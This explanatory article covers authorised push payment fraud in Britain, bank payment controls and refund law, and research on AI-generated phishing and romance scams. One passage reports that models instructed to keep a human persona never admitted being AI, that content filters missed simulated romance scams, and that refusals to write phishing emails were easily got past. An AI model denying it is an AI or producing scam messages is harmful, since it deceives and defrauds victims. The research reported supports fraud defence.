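# Payment controls and user vigilance as safeguards against AI-scaled fraud

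## How a scam becomes a payment

Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is a scam in which a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money personally, usually by bank transfer. The criminal may pose as a bank, a police officer, an online seller or a romantic partner. Artificial intelligence has made the deception less work, because software can now write the messages, copy a voice and carry on a conversation, but most of these scams still have to end in a payment. There are therefore two broad ways to protect people. One relies on them to notice the deception, and the other limits what a deceived person's payment instruction can do.

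Victims of APP fraud in the United Kingdom lost £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance, the banks' trade association, compiles the report from its members' records. Since October 2024, UK payment providers (banks and other firms that hold accounts and send or receive payments) have had to refund most victims.

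### From the phone call to the transfer

In an invented example, a customer's phone rings and shows her bank's number. The caller sounds like an officer she knows at her branch because he has used AI software to clone the officer's voice from a recording. He tells her that a thief has got into her account and that she must move £4,000 to a "safe account" before it is stolen. She sends the money through her banking app. The safe account belongs to a stranger, but the caller controls it.

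The sum is realistic. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) puts the average loss at £3,516 for the bank's customers who fell for any kind of impersonation scam in the year to June 2026. Criminals who pose as banks or the police tend to take more. UK Finance recorded losses of £55.5 million across 6,016 such cases in 2025, an average of about £9,200.

The scammer first has to contact the victim. Callers of this type often research the victim beforehand, using data from breaches and earlier scams, to sound genuine. Putting a false number on the victim's screen takes little skill. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, describes a service called Russian Comms that sold number spoofing for £350 a month until the National Crime Agency shut it down in 2024. Scams that start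 by phone or text are less common than those that start online, but the average loss is larger. In 2025, phone and text scams made up 17% of British APP cases and 28% of the losses, while online scams made up 66% of cases and 32% of losses.

The caller then has to win the customer's trust and keep it until the money has gone. The number and the voice help, but callers also rely heavily on haste. Take Five's *Impersonation scams*, a page from the banks' public awareness campaign, lists pressure among the usual tactics. Lloyds describes criminals who turn the customer against her own bank by claiming it is involved in the fraud, then coach her to lie if a real employee asks about the transfer.

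After that, the instruction can be short: an account number, a sort code (the six digits that identify a British bank or branch), a name to type, and a reason to give if anybody asks. Nothing looks wrong at the payment stage. The customer logs in on her own phone with her own fingerprint, so she passes the checks meant to keep thieves out. About four in five APP payments in 2025 went through mobile banking. The invented customer sends her £4,000 in one payment, though real victims of bank and police impersonation made about three payments per case.

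### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

A fraud is unauthorised when someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for example with stolen card details, and authorised when the account holder is deceived into making it. The difference can be very small. If the caller had talked the customer into reading out a one-time passcode and then emptied the account himself, the loss would have been unauthorised, even with the same call, the same voice and nearly the same story.

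Unauthorised fraud is more common than APP fraud, but the average case is smaller. UK Finance's members recorded 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, averaging about £184, and 248,070 cases of APP fraud, averaging about £2,300. Banks are fairly good at stopping unauthorised fraud, and blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted. APP fraud is harder for them to stop because the genuine customer gives the payment instruction.

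The law has also treated the two differently. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, according to *Fraudulent payments* (2016, last updated May 2026), a guide from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. The bank can refuse if the customer acted fraudulently, allowed the payment by failing to protect a card, PIN or password, or authorised the payment. For years, the last of these grounds left many victims of APP fraud with no right to a refund.

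A 2023 Supreme Court case shows how firm the old position was. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023), Barclays phoned her to confirm each payment before sending the money. She argued that the bank should have refused her instructions, but the court held that a bank has no such duty when the customer gives the instruction herself. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes the central passage of the judgment, under which a bank has a "strict" duty to pay as its customer instructs if the account is in credit.

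The reimbursement requirement of October 2024 changed who bears the loss but did not require banks to judge their customers' decisions. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the sending and receiving providers split the cost of a refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer in the £4,000 case would probably get her money back, less an excess of up to £100 that her bank may keep. The criminals would keep whatever they had moved. Mrs Philipp would still not be covered, because the rule excludes payments abroad.

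### Why the money is hard to get back

Suppose the customer had instead paid £4,000 by card for furniture that never came. Her bank could have tried a chargeback, which is a claim under the card network's rules to recover the money from the seller. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, a customer cannot demand a chargeback, the seller can contest it, and the card network may have to arbitrate. Still, the seller has to answer the claim under a set procedure. If she had paid by credit card, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act could also have made the lender liable for the seller's failure. A bank transfer carries neither protection, as the consumer advice site MoneySavingExpert warned shoppers when "pay by bank" buttons began to appear at online checkouts.

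A British transfer usually travels over Faster Payments, which carried 94% of APP payments in 2025. The receiving bank accepts or rejects each payment, and the outcome becomes irrevocable within 10 to 15 seconds. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) ("A2A" means account to account) examined 21 months of single payments, of which receiving banks rejected 0.2%. Pay.UK, which operates the system, aimed to make this finality more visible to shops, which want to know that a payment is certain before they release the goods. Finality hurts deceived customers, but honest recipients value it, so any safeguard that weakens it would also put honest recipients at a disadvantage.

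Criminals use mule accounts to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some account holders knowingly take part for a fee. Others answered a fake job advertisement, were coerced, or are themselves victims of a romance scam. Most of the known mule accounts that Westmore and Owen studied were more than a year old, and about a fifth were more than five years old, which makes them harder to spot than new accounts.

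The data, from Lloyds Bank, cover £7.2 million that left such accounts over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money that came in was gone within 15 minutes, and a further 25% within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. On those averages, about £2,100 of the customer's £4,000 would be gone within an hour, and less than £600 would remain after a day. The data come from one bank, and Lloyds Banking Group paid for the research. But the speed matters more than the exact percentages, because a customer who believes that her money is safe has no reason to report anything that afternoon.

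Faster Payments carried 57% of the money out of the mule account, often to what investigators call a second-generation mule, which receives its funds from another mule rather than from a victim. Nearly a fifth went on debit cards, some of it to money transfer firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, and a tenth was withdrawn as cash. Each transfer can involve another firm, and some firms are less careful than others. Westmore and Owen cite 2023 figures from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator showing that a group of smaller providers handled just over 8% of all Faster Payments but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. The FCA's review *Proceeds of fraud* found that some firms holding stolen money did not respond quickly enough when another institution alerted them.

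### Two families of safeguard

Vigilance is the payer's own effort to notice a scam or follow a checking habit before paying. Lloyds advises customers to hang up and call back on a number they trust. This habit is good because it does not depend on suspicion. The customer could have believed every word and still ended the scam by ringing her branch, where the real officer would have known nothing about the call. The habit fails if she forgets it, or if the caller has convinced her that the branch is part of the crime.

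A payment control is a rule or feature of the payment system that limits where, when or how much money can move, whatever the payer believes. If her bank capped transfers to new payees at £1,000 a day, the customer would lose £1,000 that afternoon but have a night to think or tell somebody before she sent more. A 24-hour delay would give her the same time before any of the money moved. Escrow, in which a third party holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, would not help her. It suits purchase scams, in which the seller takes payment and disappears. These made up 71% of British APP cases in 2025. All these controls also slow down or complicate honest payments, which far outnumber fraudulent ones.

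A compulsory refund is a payment control, although it does not affect the transfer itself. It limits how much the victim can lose and gives the firms that now bear the loss a reason to build the other controls.

In practice the families overlap. The name check, for example, compares the payee name that the customer types with the name on the receiving account. Banks had to change their systems to offer it, and it runs whether or not the customer is paying attention, but it protects her only if she heeds the result. If her app reports a mismatch, the caller will have an answer ready, such as that the bank opens safe accounts in an officer's name for security, and she can still go ahead with the payment. A bank could turn the check into a full control by blocking every mismatch, but that would also block people who had misspelt their builder's name. Barclays' calls to Mrs Philipp had the same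 weakness, because the bank was questioning someone the fraudsters had already convinced.

The refund rule also requires vigilance from customers. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who fell short of the Consumer Standard of Caution, the minimum care the rule expects, which includes considering warnings and promptly reporting a suspected scam. It cannot refuse if the customer's vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

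### Three positions

Cases of bank and police impersonation, the type of scam in the £4,000 case, fell in Britain from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance thinks advertising and warnings are the likely cause, which would support relying on alert users. It may be right, but banks were also tightening their own controls during part of that period, and the figures cannot separate the two effects. The fall may not last, as Lloyds saw these scams rise by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

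A second camp would restrict payments and shift liability to the firms that process them. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to regulators in 2016 and spent a decade campaigning for compulsory refunds. Supporters argue that a bank sees millions of payments and can change its systems, while a customer sees only one phone call.

Others want to stop scams earlier, at the social media platforms and phone networks where they begin and at the AI models that produce the scripts and voices. UK Finance uses its figures on where scams start to argue for legal duties on technology and telecoms firms. Its members pay for the refunds and would gain from sharing the cost, and the figures rely on victims' own accounts, which UK Finance concedes are not definitive. Which? nevertheless agrees about the platforms, and has accused Meta and other technology giants of letting fraudsters run rampant.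 The camps overlap a good deal and disagree mainly about which safeguard to rely on most.

Whether a scam becomes a payment depends largely on whether people can be taught to resist it. A warning that customers remember in a survey may not help them when a familiar voice tells them to hurry.

It is unclear whether payment rules cut fraud or move it. Frontier Economics estimated that the monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of the refund rule than in 2023, but scams through international payments, which the rule does not cover, increased. In some scams, the victim never transfers money to the scammer. Lloyds described a case in which a fake police officer instructed an 85-year-old customer to buy gold bars. The customer bought £188,000 worth over five months and handed them to a man who came to collect them.

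Frontier Economics estimated the extra cost to payment providers at £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds. Nobody has a good figure for the legitimate payments that arrive late or not at all.

BioCatch, a fraud detection company, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025 than in the year before. If calls like the one in the £4,000 case become ten times as common and customers stay as careful as they are now, roughly ten times as many calls will succeed. Would a cap, a delay or a name check hold up any better as attempts increase?

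## What AI changes for the scammer

A scammer has to reach many people, persuade a few of them and, in some schemes, keep one talking for weeks before any money moves. AI can help with all of this, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that AI makes tailored messages cheap to produce. They have also shown that these messages persuade more people than bulk scam mail does, though estimates of the gap vary widely. The main evidence on long relationships run by software is one small trial and a large set of interviews.

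Most of the experiments concern phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into following a link or giving away information. Researchers can test this with a harmless link, but they cannot ethically run a trial in which strangers lose their savings, so what happens between the click and the payment is still mostly guesswork.

### Cheaper attempts

Bulk scam email has cost almost nothing for decades. Spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each message to the recipient, used to be expensive because somebody had to research each recipient and write the message. For *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this work themselves for four people, and it took about 34 minutes per person, most of it research. Their automated system, which ran on large language models, the type of software behind chatbots such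 as ChatGPT, did both the research and the writing for about four cents an email. When a person checked and corrected its output, that took under three minutes an email.

Scammers do not need the best models to produce tailored phishing emails cheaply. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used small models that fit on a single graphics card and started with only the email addresses of staff at a German university. They produced 4,010 tailored emails in roughly two days for about $120, or three cents each. A senior researcher, limited to seven minutes an email, needed nearly twelve hours to write 100.

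Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a phisher could earn. Their model multiplies the money from a successful scam by the chance that the recipient clicks and the chance that a click leads to money. They set the first at $136, an industry estimate, and the last at 2.35%. In their own trial, about 54% of recipients clicked on expert and automated emails alike, so either kind would bring in about $1.73 per email on average. An expert who spends half an hour on each email would make about $3.50 an hour. The automated system takes about a minute of a person's time per email, and its owner would make about $100 an hour after running costs.

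Nobody knows the value of q for fraud. The 2.35% is a median conversion rate from legitimate online marketing. The researchers also tried 0.6%, and at that rate an American using the automated system would earn less than the average US wage. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment, and accept that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. The omission is serious for APP fraud, because talking a victim through a bank transfer can be the longest part of the scammer's work. The ratio between the two hourly incomes is more reliable than either income, because m and q affect both equally, so the ratio reduces to thirty minutes of labour against one.

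The researchers estimate that building the system also costs about $16,000. A phisher on the world average wage would recover this after roughly 9,900 emails if q were 2.35%, and after nearly 46,000 if it were 0.6%. Both numbers are small compared with the volume of ordinary spam, so the building cost would deter an amateur more than an organised group.

### More persuasive messages

The 54% figure comes from a trial in which Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people to four groups and sent each person one test email. Of those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

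Czybik and colleagues found much lower click rates among 7,741 university employees. Excluding emails that never arrived, 3.9% of recipients clicked on generic emails and 10.4% clicked on emails tailored by software (10.0% if undelivered emails are counted). Emails that a senior researcher tailored by hand reached 24.2%, though only 99 people received one.

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably the recipients. Heiding's team recruited volunteers around universities, offered them a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". The volunteers had also given their university and field of work, which helped the software find the right person and pick a suitable subject. The employees in the German study had not volunteered. A week earlier, their university had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming, sent them training material and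 told them to delete anything suspicious. Most people read their email under neither of these conditions, and the click rate for an ordinary inbox could well lie between the two results.

The two teams also used different AI models. Heiding's team used some of the strongest commercial models of 2024, while Czybik's team chose small ones because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid commercial services that might notice the fraud. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets than the small models had.

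The American and German studies compared AI with different kinds of human-written email. In the American trial, experts wrote one email about a research project that would suit most people in a university, so the claim that AI equals human experts rests on a comparison with a good template. In the German study, the researcher wrote a separate email for each target, and the small models got less than half as many clicks as the researcher did.

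Even the tie with the template is uncertain. Because of a formatting error, 11 of the 24 expert emails displayed the link incorrectly, and 72% of their recipients clicked. Among the 13 people who got the email as intended, about 38% clicked. With groups this small, one more click moves the rate by four percentage points. The trial can therefore show that automated emails did far better than ordinary scam mail, but it cannot rank them against expert emails.

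The relative effect of tailoring is a better guide than the absolute rates. Tailoring multiplied clicks by about four and a half in the American trial and by a little over two and a half in the German one. The German figure probably overstates the software's effect, because the tailored emails went only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none, who may differ in other ways. Another 600 employees with public profiles received generic emails, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup. Compared with their average of roughly 6%, the click rate for tailored emails was somewhat less than twice as high.

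Good prose alone did not raise click rates in the German study. Generic emails written by a model had a click rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.1% for those written by a person. The software's contribution was information about the recipient, but more information did not always help. Among employees with the least public information, 12.7% clicked on the tailored email, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik's team found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and strayed further from the facts, which made the emails vaguer.

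A survey had a similar result. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails, each with one of four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28%. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did requests that would not normally arrive by email. The participants knew that every message was fake and reported only what they thought they would do, so the survey is better evidence of why such messages work than of how often they do.

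Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes. Heiding's team would have left 71% of the AI emails from their 2024 trial unchanged, compared with 25% in a similar 2023 exercise. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2% for hand-written emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That bound seems too low, since one person wrote those emails at seven minutes each.

None of these figures, whether 54% or 10%, is the share of people who would lose money. A person who clicks still has to enter a password or card number, or keep talking to the scammer and then make a transfer. People can stop at any of those points, and the bank has a chance to intervene at the transfer.

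### Relationships run by software

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised crime groups run many of these schemes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. They spoke to 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leader or money launderer.

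The insiders described something like a production line. Junior workers send the first messages and drop anyone who seems poor, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. They spend weeks winning the trust of the people who remain, then hand them over to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the contact and trust-building work. The paper's headline claim, that 87% of scam labour is open to automation, combines this one division's head count with the researchers' judgement that software can do scripted text chat.

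The workers' current use of AI gives that judgement some support. The researchers asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 said that ChatGPT was part of the daily routine. Workers used it to polish their tone, write in languages they did not speak, and draft replies based on the chat history. Some groups were testing whether it could help one worker handle more victims at once.

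No insider described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage, let alone an entire scam. They said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall and police put more pressure on the compounds. But they expect people to keep control of the final stage, because insiders consistently called it too important to hand to software. If so, AI would multiply the conversations that lead up to a payment, but securing the payment would still depend on a limited number of skilled people.

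Cheaper conversations would probably also change who becomes a victim. The workers drop poor or hesitant targets because weeks of attention are expensive. A scammer who could provide that attention for a few dollars would have less reason to drop them.

To test whether software could win trust over time, the researchers recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, and had each of them text two strangers for seven days. The volunteers believed both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent. Twenty-two volunteers finished the week. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) with the human's. The volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and gave it higher scores on standard trust questionnaires, and one called its company "almost addictive".

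The trial favored the AI in several ways. Its human rivals were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real target can stop replying. And installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is a much smaller step than sending that friend your savings. Still, the trial showed that an AI agent could pass as a person for a week with people who were not looking for a machine. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human.

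The researchers tested two kinds of safeguards that AI companies use to prevent misuse of their models. In the first test, they instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then repeatedly asked each one whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it.

They then ran three content filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, over 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly identified none of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always because of an innocent line, such as a teasing remark that it classed as harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and demands, whereas the early weeks of a romance scam sound like friendship. The companies offer these filters to outside developers, and the test does not cover any monitoring they do of their own chatbots.

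Most models also refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but the refusals did not delay the project for long. The researchers point out that the only difference between a very good phishing email and a legitimate one is the sender's intention, which the model cannot detect.

All three teams used models released in 2024 or early 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the results likely understate what AI can now do for a scammer. The trials also used only text, so they do not show how much a cloned voice would add to a call like the one from the fake bank officer, where the victim has minutes to decide and cannot reread anything.

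### What the loss figures count

The experiments cannot show how much money AI-assisted scammers take. The main official figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers about a million complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. This was the first annual report to include AI figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year to compare them with.

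Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a company's boss or supplier to obtain a payment, accounts for $30 million. Victims of "distress" scams, in which the caller may use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, reported losing a little over $5 million. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because a large share came from investment scams, where losses are high with or without AI.

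The count is almost certainly too low in one respect, because a complaint gets the label only if it mentions AI, and a person who receives a fluent email cannot know what wrote it. Only 803 of 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (0.4%) carried the label, as did 135 of 24,768 about business email compromise. Those shares are hard to believe when a tailored email costs three cents and workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT every day. The FBI similarly concludes that many victims of investment scams, where total losses exceeded $8 billion, do not realise how far AI may be involved.

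In other respects the count may be too high. The FBI's definition requires only that the complaint mention AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software would count, even if the scammer used no AI. So would a complaint from someone who wrongly guessed that the voice on the phone was a clone. Where scammers did use AI, they may have used it only for a minor task, such as translation, in a scheme that would have worked without it. The total still includes the victim's whole loss, so it cannot show how much extra fraud AI has caused.

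Many victims also never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the group appears to have scaled up the FBI's AI-labelled losses by the same factor as the total. That would account for unreported losses but would not correct the labelling errors.

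## The case for relying on alert users

Banks, regulators and police forces have responded to AI-assisted scams partly by urging people to take more care, and bank associations argue for this most forcefully. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said in October 2025 that the best way to win the fight against fraud is to help customers "spot scams before they can do any damage", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) calls for continued efforts to encourage consumers to take "sensible steps". Its chief executive, Simon Birmingham, would tie any compensation to a firm's breach of its code, because he thinks refunds otherwise just "shuffle losses around the economy".

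Some regulators also ask consumers to be careful. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) quotes Colm Kincaid, one of the bank's deputy governors, as saying that consumers can make it harder for criminals by being cautious online. He also told banks and technology companies to improve their controls, and three months later The Irish Times published *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Hardly anyone, then, wants to rely on vigilance alone. The dispute is over how much to expect of customers, and the bank associations have a stake in it because their members would pay for many of the alternatives.

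### What the payer can do that a bank cannot

The best argument for vigilance is that the definition of the crime depends on what the customer intended. Under the UK regulator's definition, which Frontier Economics quotes, a transfer is an APP scam if the money goes to someone the customer did not intend to pay, or for a purpose she did not intend. If her bank sees £4,000 going to a new payee, the payment could be a deposit for a roofer or a transfer to a criminal's "safe account". She knows which one she means to make, and Lloyds urges customers to tell the bank the truth when it asks.

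This argument is only partly right. The customer knows what she intends, but she is wrong about who controls the account she is paying, and the receiving bank may know more about that than she does. A bank therefore needs her help to recognise the scam, and she may need its help just as much.

Vigilance also works wherever the money goes. The UK refund rule excludes payments abroad and, as Which? points out, transfers between accounts at the same bank. In Ireland, cross-border payments made up 69.8% of the value of all payment fraud, including card fraud, in 2025. A limit on bank transfers would have done little for the customer who bought gold bars for a fake police officer, since she was paying a jeweller. Phoning the police on a number she already trusted could have ended the scam before the first of her eight purchases, but the caller had told her that talking to anyone could harm the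 investigation.

A careful payer does not hold up anybody else's payment. The Central Bank of Ireland found that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. A rule that delayed 1% of honest payments would therefore delay about 100 for every fraudulent payment it could catch. Calling back to confirm a payment also takes time, but the payer can reserve it for the payments that matter.

Another argument for relying on users is the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions, which UK financial law already includes, as Finextra's *Industry calls for clarity on the PSR’s APP fraud proposals* notes. People make payments that look odd to a bank, such as a large gift to a new partner, and most adults would resent having to justify them. But a customer who is tricked into sending £4,000 to a thief intends to protect her savings, so stopping the payment would arguably serve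 her decision better than making it. However, a bank that stops a legitimate payment overrides a customer who knew what she was doing.

Finally, an alert person can protect others. If a customer recognises the scam and reports the account number, the receiving bank can act before the next victim pays into it. Kincaid similarly says that victims' reports help firms identify patterns of fraud. But 38% of Irish fraud victims never tell their provider or any authority. Reports also have to reach somebody who can use them. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, Benda (2026) told a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that phone users already report scam texts, but that the impersonated businesses often cannot see the reports.

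### Campaigns, training and warnings

Public campaigns try to teach people a short message before a scammer calls. The British banks' Take Five campaign uses the slogan "Stop, Challenge, Protect", which UK Finance (2026) explains as pausing before parting with money, asking whether the request could be fake, and contacting the bank at once if something has gone wrong. More than 2,500 American banks have joined #BanksNeverAskThat, which teaches customers what a real bank would not ask for, or a sister campaign about cheques. *A national campaign to fight impostor scams targeting seniors* (Mehta, 2026) describes the Never Ever Campaign, a similar effort by US government agencies. Its organisers supply free scripts, graphics and newsletter text, on the theory that people who keep hearing the same message will pause when a suspicious request arrives.

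Employers add training, often with harmless test messages like those the German university sent its staff. Banks also train employees to watch for fraud against customers. Benda says branch staff learn to notice customers who are in a great hurry, insist on secrecy or seem to be taking instructions over the phone. The American Bankers Association calls part of this work "breaking the scam spell", because staff often have to persuade a customer who trusts the criminal more than she trusts them.

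Warnings before payment reach people at the most useful moment. In a February 2026 poll for the association, three in five US consumers said they had received a fraud alert about suspicious activity on their account, and 96% of those found it valuable. This is weak evidence about APP fraud, because a customer learns something new from an alert about a stolen card, whereas the customer in the £4,000 case already knows about her transfer and believes it is necessary.

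Some evidence suggests that careful people lose less to fraud. In a survey of almost 3,000 adults, the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced* (2026) found that risky online behaviour predicted fraud better than age, income or education, and that people who knew more about fraud had a lower predicted exposure. But people who take risks online may also spend more time there and meet more scams, so the survey cannot show that teaching them caution would protect them.

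### Spotting the fake or following a procedure

Much of the advice asks people either to detect fraud, by judging whether a message, voice or face is genuine, or to follow a procedure, by taking a set step every time, whatever they think of the caller.

Scams become harder for people to detect as the fakes improve. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator, in advice for International Fraud Awareness Week, still told the public that scam emails often contain spelling mistakes and poor grammar. Software that writes fluent English for a few cents has made that clue much less useful. Benda accepts that the old signs, such as awkward speech and flawed images, are becoming less reliable, and says that advice should not require people to become "deepfake experts". Caller ID is also unreliable. Two large American banks reported that 40% of the calls that seemed to come from their own numbers were spoofed.

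In the £4,000 case, the customer would probably not detect the fraud, because the number, the voice and the story all seem right. She might notice a delay or an odd phrase, but the caller has made her too frightened to listen for one.

Users can follow a procedure that doesn't depend on how good the fake is. If a caller claims to be an officer at a user's bank, she hangs up and rings the number on her bank card, not one the caller gives her. In Britain she can also ring 159, a short number that connects people to their bank. Even a perfect copy of the officer's voice gives the caller no advantage, because he is no longer on the line.

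Lloyds tells customers to hang up and call back if they are "unsure" about a call. This still depends on customers detecting the fraud, and a customer who recognises the voice feels sure. The Payment Systems Regulator's wording is better because it tells customers to call back whenever somebody who claims to be from the bank gets in touch and asks for money, whether or not they have doubts.

A family code word works in a similar way when a caller imitates a relative's voice. The FBI (2025) recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase. Clara Moskowitz, an editor quoted in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, chose one with her parents and sister, based on a funny story about her father's childhood, and hoped they would remember it if a scammer ever called. The word makes the caller prove their identity, but it would not help in the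 £4,000 case, where the caller poses as a bank officer.

Another procedure is to always refuse certain requests. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports advice from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, that no real bank contacts customers to tell them to transfer their savings for safety. A customer who has learned this rule can refuse the £4,000 transfer without judging whether the voice is real. The weakness is that the caller can change the request. The fake police officer who wanted gold bars said the bars carried evidence, and a rule about transferring savings does not obviously cover that.

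A fraudulent caller cannot make a call-back fail, so he has to prevent it. He may tell the customer to stay on the line, or turn her against her own branch. Benda therefore adds the rule "If it's a secret, it's a scam", which makes any attempt to stop her calling a reason to call. She may not remember the rule when her savings seem to be disappearing. A customer who calls back whenever the bank rings, even about something trivial, is probably more likely to do so when frightened than one who calls back only in emergencies.

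Calling back also works only when there is somebody genuine to call. That is the case when scammers impersonate banks or the police, which accounted for about 10% of British APP losses in 2025 but only 2.4% of cases. Someone who buys a non-existent sofa from a stranger has no real seller to call and needs a different habit, such as paying by card. Romance scams are harder still, because the victim has only ever dealt with the scammer. Benda concedes that the emotional bond can make it "extraordinarily difficult" to intervene even when relatives or bank staff see clear signs. He concludes that older people should not have to tell a relative's voice from a synthetic one unaided, and that the lasting solution is to keep criminals off phone networks and online platforms.

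### What British law asks of customers

The UK refund rule turns a small part of this advice into a legal standard. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), in force since October 2024, a bank may expect four things of a customer:

- She should have regard to any intervention by her bank, the police or another competent authority.
- She should report the scam promptly once she learns of it or suspects it, and no later than 13 months after the last payment.
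- She should answer reasonable and proportionate requests for information about her claim.
- She should let the bank report the scam to the police, or report it herself.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), banks cannot add to these four duties in their terms and conditions. HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) calls the bar "very low for consumers" and notes that only the first duty applies before the customer pays. None of the four requires customers to hang up, call back or check anything on their own initiative. Take Five advises customers to stop and challenge the caller. If the bank never intervened, a customer who did neither could still meet the standard in full by reporting the scam promptly and cooperating with the claim.

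To refuse a refund, the bank must prove that the customer failed one of the four duties through gross negligence, which the regulator interprets as a "significant degree of carelessness", worse than ordinary negligence. The bank can rely on a warning only if it was specific to the customer, the scam and the payment, and conveyed how likely the payment was to be fraudulent. A customer who goes ahead despite such a warning is not automatically grossly negligent. The bank has to consider how clear the warning was, how complex the scam was, how far the scammer had manipulated her and whether she has made similar claims before.

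Suppose a scam caller persuades a bank customer to send £4,000 to a new payee, and her app shows the same scam warning before every such payment. The bank could not refuse a refund just because she tapped past the warning. Its case would be stronger if an employee had phoned her, told her the account almost certainly belonged to a criminal, and heard her repeat the lie the caller had taught her. Even then, the bank would have to take the coaching into account and consider whether it should have paused or stopped the payment itself, since a clearer warning makes it harder to justify sending the money.

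Banks must decide case by case whether the exemption for vulnerable customers applies. The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as somebody who is "especially susceptible to harm" because of personal circumstances, as quoted by the law firm Allen & Overy. The Payment Systems Regulator warns banks against mistaking vulnerability for negligence when the same person repeatedly falls for similar scams.

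Banks had wanted customers to carry more of the risk. The voluntary code that preceded the refund rule let them refuse refunds to customers who had not taken sufficient account of warnings. UK Finance (2022) argued that a gross negligence test "sets the bar too high", and proposed reducing each refund in proportion to the customer's own negligence. A 25% reduction in the £4,000 case would leave the customer with £3,000, and the two banks would pay £1,500 each. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), many in the industry also told the regulator that its test gave customers too little reason to take care. The regulator kept the test, and the 2026 evaluation found no evidence of significant moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026).

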